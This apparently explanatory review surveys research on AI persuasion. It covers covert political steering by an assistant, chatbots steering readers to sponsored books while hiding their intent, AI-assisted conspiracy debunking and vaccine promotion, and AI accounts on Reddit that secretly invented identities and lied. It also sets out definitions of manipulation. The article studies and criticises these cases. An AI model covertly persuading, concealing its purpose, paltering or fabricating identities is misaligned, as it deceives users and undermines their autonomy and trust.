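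The tenfold gap is between effects measured at the end of the study, and the gap in lasting influence could be narrower. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later, but dropped it because the covert effect was so small. The tuition effect that Chen and colleagues measured shrank to about 38 percent of its original size in five weeks. If the overt conversation's effect had shrunk as much, it would have been about 0.14, or twice the covert effect on the people reached.

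Hearing more covert arguments did not seem to change people's opinions more. The researchers used people's earlier conversations to predict how many openings they would offer for such arguments. The third with the most predicted openings averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but their opinions moved no further. This is weak evidence, because if every such conversation had the same small effect, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 standard deviations more, too little for this experiment to detect.

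An earlier pilot with the same assistant suggests that secrecy was not the main reason the covert effect was small. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, so the subject was certain to come up. They had secretly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media benefits mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the covert effect in the main experiment. Three weeks later the difference was 0.10, and by the final survey it was no longer detectable.

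Velez and colleagues conclude that an AI company would have to persuade openly to have a meaningful effect. The pilot suggests an exception for subjects that users want to discuss at length anyway.

### What users noticed

Even though these arguments were brief, the covert group agreed slightly more than people who had the ordinary assistant that the assistant was biased and trying to persuade them, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. The overt chatbot scored 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral one on trying to persuade, while the covert assistant scored only 0.13 higher.

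Velez and colleagues argue that a company could persuade more people by pushing harder, but more of them would notice and some might leave. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok conspicuously brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.

There is little evidence, however, that users would leave. The covert group reported about as much trust in the assistant as the other participants and sent about as many messages. Payment may have kept them from leaving, but people who rely on an assistant for work might also put up with some bias.

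### What the experiment leaves open

Covert persuasion was probably easier in the experiment than it would be in ordinary life, because the researchers paid people to keep using the assistant, steered them toward economic topics and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. They expect even smaller effects in a prominent election.

Other features of the study may have made persuasion harder. The instruction was deliberately restrained, and nobody had trained the models to persuade. Such training made models more persuasive in the *Science* experiment. The assistant did not rely on slanted sources. Participants had used it for only about four weeks beforehand, and they knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. Only about one in 1,100 of those invited enrolled, and the sample was more Democratic and more politically engaged than voters in general.

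Even a small effect can change many minds if a company already has a large audience. Showing Chen and colleagues' advertisement to 130 million American adults would, on the rough estimate given earlier, change about 57,000 minds. If the same number of people used a covertly persuasive assistant as often as these participants did, a one-point effect would change 1.3 million. The true effect could easily be zero, and no single assistant has that many American adults using it in this way. Still, Velez and colleagues accept that effects of this size could matter in a close election.

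A campaign or charity, by contrast, usually has no assistant of its own, so its agent has to contact strangers, as Ashley did. This experiment did not test that kind of agent.

### How often people bring up politics

An assistant has the best opportunity to persuade when the user raises the subject. Two analyses by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, and one by the newsletter Free Systems measure how often this happens in the United States.

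Free Systems' *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* used data Anthropic released for April and May 2026 and found that politics ranked 66th of 189 topics, about level with home furnishing. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 conversations from one week in September, and Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) gives figures for Election Day.

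| Period in 2026 | Subject of the conversation | Share of US Claude conversations |
|---|---|---|
| April–May | Mainly politics | about 0.5% |
| September | Any mention of politics, policy or social issues | 5.75% |
| September | Elections or voting | 0.51% |
| September | Whom or what to vote for | 0.01% |
| Election Day | Any mention of politics, broadly defined | about 10% |
| Election Day | Elections or voting | more than 5% |

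For most of the year, these figures support Simon and Kalla's view. When people do discuss politics with Claude, they mostly want information. Free Systems found that only 3 percent of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation. The experimental assistant shows a similar pattern, with about 0.7 percent of its conversations during the eight weeks concerning the midterms.

But interest in politics rises around elections. Free Systems compared eight states that held primaries in May with 22 that held them later, and estimated that a primary raised the share of political conversations by about 20 percent. On Election Day, the share of conversations about elections or voting was roughly ten times its September level. According to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Elections and AI in 2024*, election-related activity reached just over 1 percent of all use of Anthropic's products in the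 weeks before the 2024 US election. That figure includes use by businesses, so it isn't directly comparable with the other figures.

A small share of conversations can also involve a large share of people. In the basic income experiment, 3.4 percent of conversations reached 60 percent of the covert group, because each person had about 65 conversations. At the September rate, someone who used Claude that often would have an election conversation about once every six months on average. But these conversations are probably concentrated among people who follow politics closely, and Velez and colleagues point out that their opinions tend to be the hardest to change.

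People may be more willing to have the conversation about contests that few people follow. Anthropic found that users were much more likely to ask for help weighing their options or deciding how to vote when the contest was a judicial race or ballot measure. Someone who has never heard of either candidate for a judgeship has no opinion to defend, and may vote within an hour of asking. If an assistant's maker wanted to influence votes, these contests would be a better target than the presidential race.

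In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) simulated conversations on subjects including politics, marketing and mental health, without telling the models to persuade. All but three of the 7,657 replies contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63 percent of popular human comments on the same questions on Reddit. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the claim that persuasion is rare in everyday use. The most common technique was an appeal to logic, which appears in almost any reply that gives reasons, and the users were simulated too, so nobody's opinion could change. The audit shows that models habitually write in ways that can persuade, but not that they push people toward any particular goal, as the covert assistant did.

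### Steering what people buy

People do ask assistants for shopping recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, ran two experiments in which 2,012 frequent e-book readers browsed a real Kindle catalog and chose a book to receive. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so a participant who chose at random would pick one about 20 percent of the time.

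Participants chose a sponsored book 22.4 percent of the time when they used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books toward the top. With a chatbot that only listed those books first, the rate was 26.8 percent, a difference that could be chance. When the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people to choose sponsored books, the rate rose to 61.2 percent. The five models they tested all had similar effects, so the result does not depend on one company's system.

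In another version, where the chatbot also had to hide its intent, participants chose a sponsored book 40.7 percent of the time. Hiding its intent therefore removed about half of the chatbot's advantage over the search page, which fits the trade-off that Velez and colleagues describe. The remaining advantage was still large, and only 14.6 percent of these participants reported noticing any bias.

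There are several plausible reasons for the contrast with basic income. Everyone in the book experiments had come to choose a book, so the chatbot could make its case straight away and at length without seeming to change the subject. Most participants presumably had no opinion of the books on offer, whereas the covert political assistant was arguing against a view that almost all its users had already expressed. The book buyers also chose on the spot, so the effect did not have to last.

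The stakes were also low, which makes this a modest test. After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead, and in every condition more than 60 percent took the dollar. Salvi and colleagues stress that people the chatbot had persuaded kept their books about as often as everyone else, which suggests that it had not talked them into something they disliked. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion conditions.

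These experiments are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant could persuade a committed Democrat to become a Republican. They are more relevant when the person raises the subject and wants a recommendation, as when a voter asks about an unfamiliar ballot measure, or when people who have already decided to give ask a charity's agent where their money should go.

### Missing effects in the real world

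Tadepalli instead looks for signs of AI persuasion outside experiments, arguing that if every campaign and intelligence agency can use a superhuman persuader, its effects should be visible by now.

Tadepalli first looks at the 2026 US midterm elections, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of this spending and lost badly. Tadepalli reasons that effective AI messaging would have produced a late swing toward Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

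This is weak evidence about conversations, because the money paid for advertisements. The election result doesn't show that the advertisements failed either, because Republicans might have lost by more without them, just as Shamaine Daniels might have done worse without Ashley. Any persuasion that happened before the final polls would already have been included in them.

A few campaigns did use chatbots to text voters, and Tadepalli cites one in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied. Suppose a campaign texted every voter at that response rate, and each conversation shifted votes by 3 percentage points, about as much as the larger gap in the US election experiment:

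0.017 × 3 ≈ 0.05 percentage points

Nobody could detect a shift of 0.05 percentage points in an election where the polls were off by four points. The lack of a detectable swing is therefore compatible with chatbots persuading very well or not at all. It is evidence against the idea that campaigns have already found a way to hold persuasive conversations with most of the electorate, but few people believed they had.

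Tadepalli's second example is foreign influence operations. Since 2024, OpenAI has published reports on covert campaigns run from countries such as Russia, China and Iran with the help of ChatGPT. In the first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread to real audiences. Many of them used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts, apparently because nobody else was replying.

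This supports the claim that attention is scarce. These operations could produce endless text and were willing to deceive people, but they still didn't get an audience. However, this is little evidence about one-on-one persuasion, since an account that replies to itself isn't having a conversation with anyone else. OpenAI can also report only the operations it has detected, and the ones that attract the least suspicion are presumably harder to find. The first report is also more than two years old and describes operations that used much weaker models.

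Finally, Tadepalli cites a case found by the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, in which hundreds of fake accounts argued that Nvidia should be allowed to sell chips to China. Tadepalli doubts that any of them changed anyone's mind. That may be right, but people are bad at recognizing persuasion. Most of the book buyers did not notice that a chatbot was steering them, even when it had not been told to hide the steering.

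Covert AI persuasion seems to have worked at least once on people who had not signed up for a study. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The accounts, which used GPT-4o, were more successful at changing minds than about 98 percent of the forum's users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counselor.

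The result shows that a model can persuade people outside a paid survey. But users of r/ChangeMyView have asked strangers to argue with them, which few people ordinarily do, so the obstacle that Simon and Tadepalli emphasize is absent there.

Linch, who writes for the research group Forethought, takes a position between the two camps. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) places current models between professional and peak human level in laboratory conversations, but only between the median person and the median professional in the real world. One reason for the lower rating is that people in persuasion-heavy jobs don't seem to use AI more than other office workers do, whereas software engineers took it up very quickly once it could do much of their work.

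Linch's two ratings differ partly because they cover different things. The laboratory rating mostly covers changing someone's mind in a single typed conversation. The real-world rating also covers building relationships, deceiving people over long periods and starting movements. A model could be better than any debater at the first and mediocre at the rest. Slow adoption might also reflect legal risk or fear of embarrassment, although a tool that reliably won votes or sales would give people a strong reason to overcome both.

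Linch still expects that AI could surpass the best human persuaders fairly soon, and considers this one of the more dangerous abilities it could gain. Linch defines persuasion broadly enough to include capturing attention. If models get better at that too, the scarcity of attention that limits them now may protect people less.

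## The view that open AI persuasion can benefit people

Some people would like charities, health services and campaigns to use AI agents to persuade people, as long as each agent discloses that it is an AI and states its purpose. A health service could use an agent to talk with parents who are unsure about a vaccine, and an election office could use one to respond to rumors about dead people voting. Shamaine Daniels defended Ashley as a way for a candidate without large donors to talk with more voters. Hackenburg and colleagues think that cheap, skilled persuasion could help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded rivals. But those rivals could use the same models, so a small charity might gain less than it hopes.

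An agent can answer each person's objections aloud and in many languages. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake*, a paper about South Asians, argues that multilingual and voice-based chatbots could help people from ethnic minorities who find written health information hard to follow.

Agents also don't get tired, though this may matter less than it seems. The human persuaders Hackenburg and colleagues hired often held several conversations back to back without becoming less effective. A small charity's bigger problem is finding and paying enough persuaders.

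### Binder's argument from mutual benefit

Damon Binder argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* (2026) that a persuader's simplest method is to show people that they would benefit from doing what the persuader wants. This works best when they really would benefit, because then the persuader only has to present the evidence. Binder accepts that manipulation happens but thinks most persuasion works in this rational way. A very capable AI could therefore become extremely persuasive without tricks, by finding more actions that benefit both the person it is persuading and whoever runs the AI.

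Binder compares this to market making, in which a trader buys shares from people who want to sell now, sells them later to people who want to buy, and keeps a margin. Lyndon Johnson did something similar as Democratic leader in the US Senate. Senators got committee seats largely by seniority, so many had seats they didn't especially want. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to swap. The swaps gave them better committees and gave Johnson influence, even over senators who disliked and distrusted him. An AI that knew what thousands of people wanted could find far more trades than Johnson.

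This argument applies better when the persuader and the other person want much the same thing, as the health service and an older patient do with a free vaccine.

In the book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, a chatbot got 61 percent of people to choose a sponsored book. The sponsored books were a random fifth of the catalog, so the chatbot can't have worked just by showing each person the best book for them. Simple "Sponsored" labels did not meaningfully reduce the steering, according to The Commonplace (2026), a research newsletter. Still, the readers may not have lost much, because most people would enjoy several of the books on offer and a seller needs only one that is good enough.

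Election persuasion is harder to reconcile with Binder's account. Lin and colleagues randomly chose which candidate a model would support, and the models moved people in both directions. Harris and Trump can't both have been the better choice for the same voter. A model could argue for either candidate without saying anything false by choosing which true things to mention, as a good lawyer can.

Fundraising is a mixed case. By explaining what individual donations achieve, Claude raised more for Save the Children than professional canvassers did, and a donor who cares about children gets something they value in return. But an agent working for one charity has no reason to mention another that would do more with the money.

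Binder's argument therefore gives more reason to think that honest persuasion can be powerful than that persuaders will be honest. Binder also sees a danger even when every deal is good for the person who accepts it. Each person may gain while wishing that the AI were not becoming so powerful, but anyone who refuses loses the full benefit of the deal and barely slows the AI down. Competing AIs might make better offers, and people might have their own AI to compare them. But Binder doubts that this competition would stay even, because an AI with a small lead could use its gains to find still better deals.

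### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are the best-studied case in which AI persuasion seems to do people good. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), participants described a theory they believed and explained why they found it convincing. The researchers gave the model this explanation as the opening message, along with the participant's confidence rating, and instructed it to change the participant's mind. The model could therefore address the specific evidence each participant relied on.

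Among the experiments' 2,190 participants, three rounds of conversation with the AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 percent on average, according to *AI Might Actually Change Minds About Conspiracy Theories*, a news report on the study. The effect was still there two months later. Fact-checkers examined a sample of the AI's arguments and found 99 percent of them true, according to New Zealand's Science Media Centre.

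Later trials have extended the result to other beliefs. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 1,224 American adults who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Such theories are a hard case because they are centuries old and tied to religious and ethnic identity, but the conversations still reduced belief substantially. Velez and colleagues report an average reduction of 0.45 standard deviations across nine trials on conspiracy theories, citing the AI Trials Observatory, a regularly updated review by Tappin, Hewitt and Hackenburg. That is a large effect for a short conversation, but well below the 0.79 and 1.15 reported for the two original experiments. The first results may have been unusually good, although differences in how researchers calculate these figures could explain part of the gap.

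In the 2024 experiments, the researchers told participants that they would be talking to a neutral AI. Some participants may have changed their minds because they trusted an apparently impartial source, so the experiments don't show whether persuasion would work as well if the agent were honest about its purpose.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested this and several other explanations with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time. They told some participants beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and presented the conversation to others as a debate. In other conditions, they told the model to inform people instead of persuading them, had it write replies about half as long, or replaced the whole conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. Only telling the model to persuade without facts or arguments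 substantially reduced the effect.

This is good news for open persuasion, since it suggests that an agent can announce its aim and still keep most of its persuasive effect. However, the experiment could have missed a loss of less than half the effect, because only 132 people were in the group that knew the aim in advance and the researchers had planned the experiment to detect a halving.

The researchers also suggest that humans might do as well as AI if they could supply comparable evidence. However, few people know enough about the moon landing, chemtrails and the Kennedy assassination to answer claims about whichever one comes up.

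DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT try to correct people's misconceptions about economics, and found that it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. Saying "I am an AI and I want to change your mind" may therefore make an agent less persuasive by a smaller amount than saying that it works for the other party.

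### Vaccination

Health trials can measure what people do as well as what they believe. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* describes a trial in Shanghai and Anhui Province in early 2024. HPV is a virus that can cause cervical cancer, and most Chinese families pay for the vaccine themselves. The researchers randomly assigned 180 middle school classes to two groups. In one group, 1,294 parents of girls aged 12 to 15 could use a chatbot for two weeks, while 1,377 parents in the other received the usual care.

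By the end, 7.1 percent of the parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 percent of the other group. That is about one extra vaccination or booking for every 19 parents. The chatbot also seems to have led more parents to consult a health professional about the vaccine. In the chatbot group, 49.1 percent did so, compared with 17.6 percent of the other group.

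Because the comparison group received usual care, the trial doesn't show how much of the effect came from the conversation and how much from bringing up the vaccine at all. A reminder or a leaflet might have achieved some of it.

A trial in Hong Kong comes closer to answering this, because both groups used a chatbot. *A Hybrid Chatbot to Promote Pneumococcal Vaccination Among Older Adults* reports a test of two versions with 374 residents aged 65 or over, for whom the vaccine was free. One version gave tailored messages and used AI to answer questions as people asked them. The other gave standard information and could not answer questions. Significantly more people got vaccinated with the first version, but its messages were also tailored, so the answers may not explain the whole difference.

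Neither trial relied on high-pressure persuasion, and both promoted something doctors already recommend. The results support using chatbots to encourage vaccination, but they provide much less evidence about whether the same methods would benefit people when the advice itself is disputed.

### Election rumors

Like vaccination programs, election officials face many people who don't believe fairly clear facts. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) tested AI-written answers to election rumors on 5,432 registered American voters in the two weeks before the 2024 presidential election. "Prebunking" means refuting a false claim before people meet it in full. Most participants chatted with a GPT-4o agent that followed a script but could answer questions, while the rest read an article containing the same material. Everyone then read real published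 articles promoting the rumors, such as claims that noncitizens could swing Arizona or that "ghost voters" filled the rolls in New Mexico.

On a scale from 0 to 10, agreement with the rumors rose by about 0.19 points among people who had received unrelated material and fell by about 0.13 among those who had received the prebunking. The difference of 0.32 points shrank to 0.20 when the researchers contacted people again after the election. Agreement with rumors that the prebunking had not covered fell further, by 0.48 points, perhaps because participants had not read articles promoting those rumors shortly before.

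Trust in the national count rose by only 0.16 points, and after the election the researchers could no longer detect a difference. By then, people's confidence depended much more on whether their candidate had won.

These effects are much smaller than those in the conspiracy experiments, but the setting was harder because a real election was under way and people read the rumors right after the refutation.

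The article reduced belief in the rumors about as well as the chatbot did. Only 624 people were in the article format, and some of them read unrelated material for comparison, so the study could have missed a small difference. But the single tailored message in *Just the Facts* also did well, and these results suggest that correcting a factual belief may not require a conversation. An election office with little money could start with a well-written page and save the chatbot for people who still have questions.

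### How accurate persuasive models are

The main objection to all this is that a persuasive agent may tell people things that aren't true. In the *Science* experiments on British political issues, Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI with web search check 466,769 claims, and confirmed on a sample that its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The methods that made models more persuasive, however, tended to make them less accurate:

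| Change | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Telling the March 2025 GPT-4o to use facts and evidence | 62% of claims accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts |
| Telling GPT-4.5 to do the same | 56% compared with 70% in one study, 72% compared with 82% in another |
| Using a reward model to choose Llama's most persuasive replies | 2.2 points lower |
| Using the March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 12.5 points lower |

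Conversations with the most persuasive setups contained an average of 22.1 checkable claims, of which 29.7 percent were inaccurate. Conversations with the average setup contained 5.6, of which 16 percent were inaccurate. The most persuasive setups therefore produced between six and seven inaccurate claims per conversation, compared with about one for the average setup.

The falsehoods may be a side effect of making so many claims rather than what persuades people. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive, though this test was weak because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 points. Separately, training models to imitate earlier successful conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate with no detectable change in persuasiveness. So it seems possible to remove many of the errors without losing much persuasiveness.

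Accuracy also depends on which side a model argues. Lin and colleagues found that models supporting the right-wing candidate made more inaccurate claims in the US, Canada and Poland. Even if a company offered every campaign the same model on the same terms, it could therefore still give one side more inaccurate claims.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on a more extreme version of this problem. The 3,996 American participants each chose a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI model then argued for or against it. The first two experiments used GPT-4o and allowed it to lie. With the standard model and its normal safeguards, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9, a difference that could be due to chance. The model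 made explicitly false claims 22.8 percent of the time when promoting a theory and 4.5 percent of the time when debunking one.

This also casts doubt on the hope that truth is naturally more persuasive. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o without safeguards, debunking was more than twice as likely as promoting conspiracies to move someone by 40 points or more. But participants thought the AI that promoted conspiracies made stronger arguments, and they rated it about as unbiased as the one that debunked them.

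People also seem to be bad at noticing false claims in ordinary political arguments. In the 2026 experiments comparing AI with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The correlation between their answers and the share of claims that were inaccurate was 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' sense of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A charity that deployed an inaccurate model might therefore get no complaints, and might even get good reviews.

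### Comparing AI with existing advocacy

Human advocates also get things wrong. In the same 2026 experiments, some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that AI persuasion should be compared with the persuasion people would otherwise have encountered, much of which is selective or misleading. An agent that is right 90 percent of the time could be better than a typical attack advertisement.

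This is a reasonable reply, but comparing percentages ignores how many more claims an AI makes. Before coaching, the elite debaters made roughly three checkable claims per conversation, while the AI made about 37. If one in ten of the AI's claims were wrong, it would tell each person almost four false things, more than a debater's total number of claims, along with more than 30 true ones. Whether that leaves someone better informed depends on which claims they remember, and Hackenburg and colleagues worry that so much information could overwhelm people.

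The reply also depends on an AI conversation replacing something worse. People may end up better informed if it replaces a misleading advertisement, but if it comes on top of the advertisement, or reaches someone who would otherwise have heard nothing, its errors add to the false claims people hear. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to find out how often each of these happens.

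There is some direct evidence that people can learn about politics from AI. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau et al., 2025) reports trials with 2,858 people in the UK on subjects including immigration and climate change. Talking with AI improved political knowledge as much as searching the web did, even when the researchers told the model to use persuasive or flattering techniques. So a persuasive style doesn't by itself misinform people. The conspiracy experiments show what can happen when a model is used to promote a false belief.

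### What a truthful persuader would have to guarantee

Since listeners can't reliably catch false claims, whoever runs the agent has to prevent them. Telling the model to be truthful helps a great deal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues repeated their experiment with an instruction to "always use accurate and truthful arguments". When the model promoted conspiracies, the share of its claims that were explicitly false fell from 22.8 to 5.9 percent, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Debunking remained about as effective as before, at 11.0 points. In some conversations the model began by promoting a theory but, as it presented accurate facts, ended up arguing against it. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost entirely refused to promote conspiracies.

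The operator would need to set a limit on errors per conversation, because a model that is 95 percent accurate still makes almost two false claims in a conversation with 37 claims. Making fewer claims would reduce errors and make checking easier, but it might also make the agent less persuasive, as seems to have happened when researchers slowed the AI to human speed.

Accurate claims are not enough either. The truthful version of the model still raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, partly through what Costello, Pelrine and colleagues call paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. A campaign's agent could say, correctly, that crime rose in a mayor's first year and leave out that it fell in the next three. Someone fact-checking each claim would find no errors. To guard against this, the agent would have to volunteer the most important facts against its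 own case. The operator could test whether it does by asking people afterwards about facts that favor each side. If they had learned only the facts that favor the agent's side, the agent would have failed.

When the agent makes a false claim, the operator should tell the people who heard it. The record of each conversation makes this possible, and corrections can work very well. One participant in the conspiracy experiments began 49 percent sure that the government spreads chemtrails to control behavior. After GPT-4o argued for the theory with fabricated evidence, the participant was 99 percent sure. A second conversation that corrected the false claims brought this down to 10 percent. On average, participants also ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But the researchers corrected people within minutes, while they were still in the study, whereas a campaign would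 have to find its audience again and get them to listen.

Someone independent of the operator would also have to check the agent's claims, since an operator has little reason to look hard for errors that its audience doesn't notice. The checks would need to cover every position the agent argues, because a model can make more errors when arguing one side of an issue than the other.

A vaccination program would give up little by accepting these conditions, because the honest case for a recommended vaccine is strong. A political campaign would give up more, because its agent would sometimes have to concede that the other candidate is right about something, while the rival's agent might not have to do the same.

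## The view that mass AI persuasion wrongs people and endangers public life

Opponents of mass AI persuasion argue that it wrongs the people it targets and damages public life. It can wrong people by manipulating them, exploiting their personal data or trying to persuade them without their consent. It can damage public life by, for instance, giving too much influence to whoever owns the best persuaders. Opponents could object on these grounds even to an agent that said nothing false and volunteered the facts against its own case. Consent could answer much of the first complaint but less of the second, because a company could gain a dangerous amount of influence over millions of people who had all agreed to talk to its agents.

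People raised both complaints in April 2025, when they learned that University of Zurich researchers had secretly run AI accounts on Reddit.

### The Zurich experiment

The forum r/ChangeMyView, where people ask others to challenge their opinions, has about 3.8 million members and bans undisclosed AI. The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025 and used dozens of accounts, according to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025). The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports more than 1,700 AI-written comments.

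The forum's moderators described the method in a post preserved as the AI Incident Database's *META* (2025). To personalize replies, one language model guessed the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their posting history, and another used these guesses to write the reply. The researchers wrote no comments themselves but checked each one for harm before it went up. In the comments that passed this check, the accounts claimed invented identities, including a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital, as well as the rape victim and the trauma counselor. The university's ethics commission had approved arguments based on people's values, but the researchers switched to personalized arguments without consulting it first.

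The accounts' success put them at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users. Linch compares this with an earlier OpenAI test, in which contractors rated arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile. The two tests measured different things, so the gap doesn't show that lying helped. Because the accounts lied so freely, their success rate also doesn't show how persuasive an honest agent would have been. The rate is based on what posters said at the time, and any change in their views may not have lasted.

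In March 2025 the researchers told the moderators what they had done. They apologized for breaking the forum's rules but defended the experiment. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible, and that the posters had asked for arguments against their views. They also thought the subject was too important not to study. Their draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), opens with experts' warnings that malicious actors could use AI to manipulate public opinion.

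The moderators filed an ethics complaint and told the forum's members in late April. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen" (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Reddit called it "improper and highly unethical" (Ho, 2025) and was making "formal legal demands" of the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

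The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter scrutiny, including coordination with communities before future experiments. It also said the project had produced important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. The moderators disagreed, arguing that publication would reward the intrusion and encourage others to repeat it. The researchers eventually decided not to publish.

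The moderators also argued that the experiment was unnecessary, because OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum. That is only partly right, since contractors rating downloaded arguments can't show whether someone changes their mind in ordinary life. Linch considers the experiment unethical but thinks its ethical breach makes it more realistic, because people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion won't follow research ethics either. But a field experiment doesn't require unwitting participants. Velez and colleagues later tested covert political persuasion on people who had enrolled in a study and knew they might see persuasive material.

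A commenter on the Retraction Watch article suggested a compromise based on the work of the ethicist Sissela Bok. People can decide whether to allow a type of secret, even when a particular secret of that type must be kept. The researchers could have asked the forum whether it would accept some deceptive posts for the sake of research. The commenter suspected that most members would have refused, but considered that a poor reason not to ask.

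### What makes influence manipulative

Almost any definition of manipulation covers the Zurich accounts, but definitions differ on whether agents that disclose that they are AI are also manipulative.

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on someone's decision-making. When someone persuades you, you can see their reasons and weigh them, and when someone coerces you, you know that you have no acceptable alternative. A manipulator interferes with how you decide without your knowing it.

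They illustrate this by supposing that you love martinis but shouldn't drink. Friends who parade martinis in front of you are tempting you, but you know it and the decision is still yours. Now suppose other friends, who want you to stay sober, secretly agree to share articles about alcohol and weight gain where you will see them. On this definition, the second group has manipulated you, even if the articles are accurate and you make the better choice.

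For Susser and colleagues, the wrong is the loss of autonomy, the ability to act for reasons you recognize as your own, so it doesn't depend on a bad outcome. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wanted to choose the furniture for his own apartment even if a decorator would do it better. In the shorter *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they call losing autonomy a deeper harm than any loss of money.

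They also recommend judging the method instead of trying to prove that it worked on a particular person. A company that secretly had its assistant insert political arguments into unrelated conversations would be using a manipulative method, even if it changed as few minds as the basic income experiment did. An agent that discloses who runs it and what it is meant to achieve would generally not count as manipulative.

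Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, thinks this account misses too many cases of manipulation. People can be manipulated even when they see exactly what is happening, for example by a guilt trip, a website that makes canceling a subscription exhausting, or an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies. Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, also objects on moral grounds that if exposing manipulation is enough to end it, governments may teach the public to spot tricks instead of stopping the people who use them.

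Klenk proposes instead that manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator chooses a method because it works, without caring whether it reveals to the other person any reasons to do what the manipulator wants. The method may happen to give good reasons, but the manipulator would have used it even if it hadn't.

AI tuned to persuade could count as manipulative under this definition. In the *Science* experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, the reward model selected the draft reply with the largest predicted effect on opinions, regardless of whether it helped the person understand the issue. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, described models tuned for influence in this way as a possible future use and counted them as manipulative. Even a campaign that told its agent to use facts could fall under the definition if the campaign chose that instruction only because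 it won the most votes in tests.

Klenk accepts that a great deal of ordinary selling also counts as manipulative, but says manipulation isn't always wrong. Parents, for example, often steer small children without explaining why. So showing that an agent manipulates people doesn't settle whether anyone may use it. El-Sayed and colleagues cite a common middle position that manipulation always counts against an action, but something more important can outweigh it.

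The definition is still useful for designing an agent. For each technique, a health service could ask whether it would keep using the technique if it raised vaccination rates without giving people any relevant information. The service would keep a clear account of side effects and drop a message that works only by making people feel guilty. An operator that measures only how well each technique works can't make this distinction.

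El-Sayed and colleagues add a list of mechanisms to look for:

- building trust and rapport
- seeming human
- personalizing the message
- deceiving people or concealing relevant facts
- using openly manipulative tactics, such as threats or fearmongering
- changing how a choice looks, for example by cherry-picking evidence

They find some of these tactics more suspect than others. Personalization does little harm in itself, and giving someone with a history of burnout reasons to take a break from work is good advice. The danger is that it makes other tactics more effective, as when an agent sends frightening messages to someone it has identified as anxious. Rapport is riskier coming from an AI because, in their view, an AI has no feelings behind its friendliness, so its rapport always carries some risk of deceiving people.

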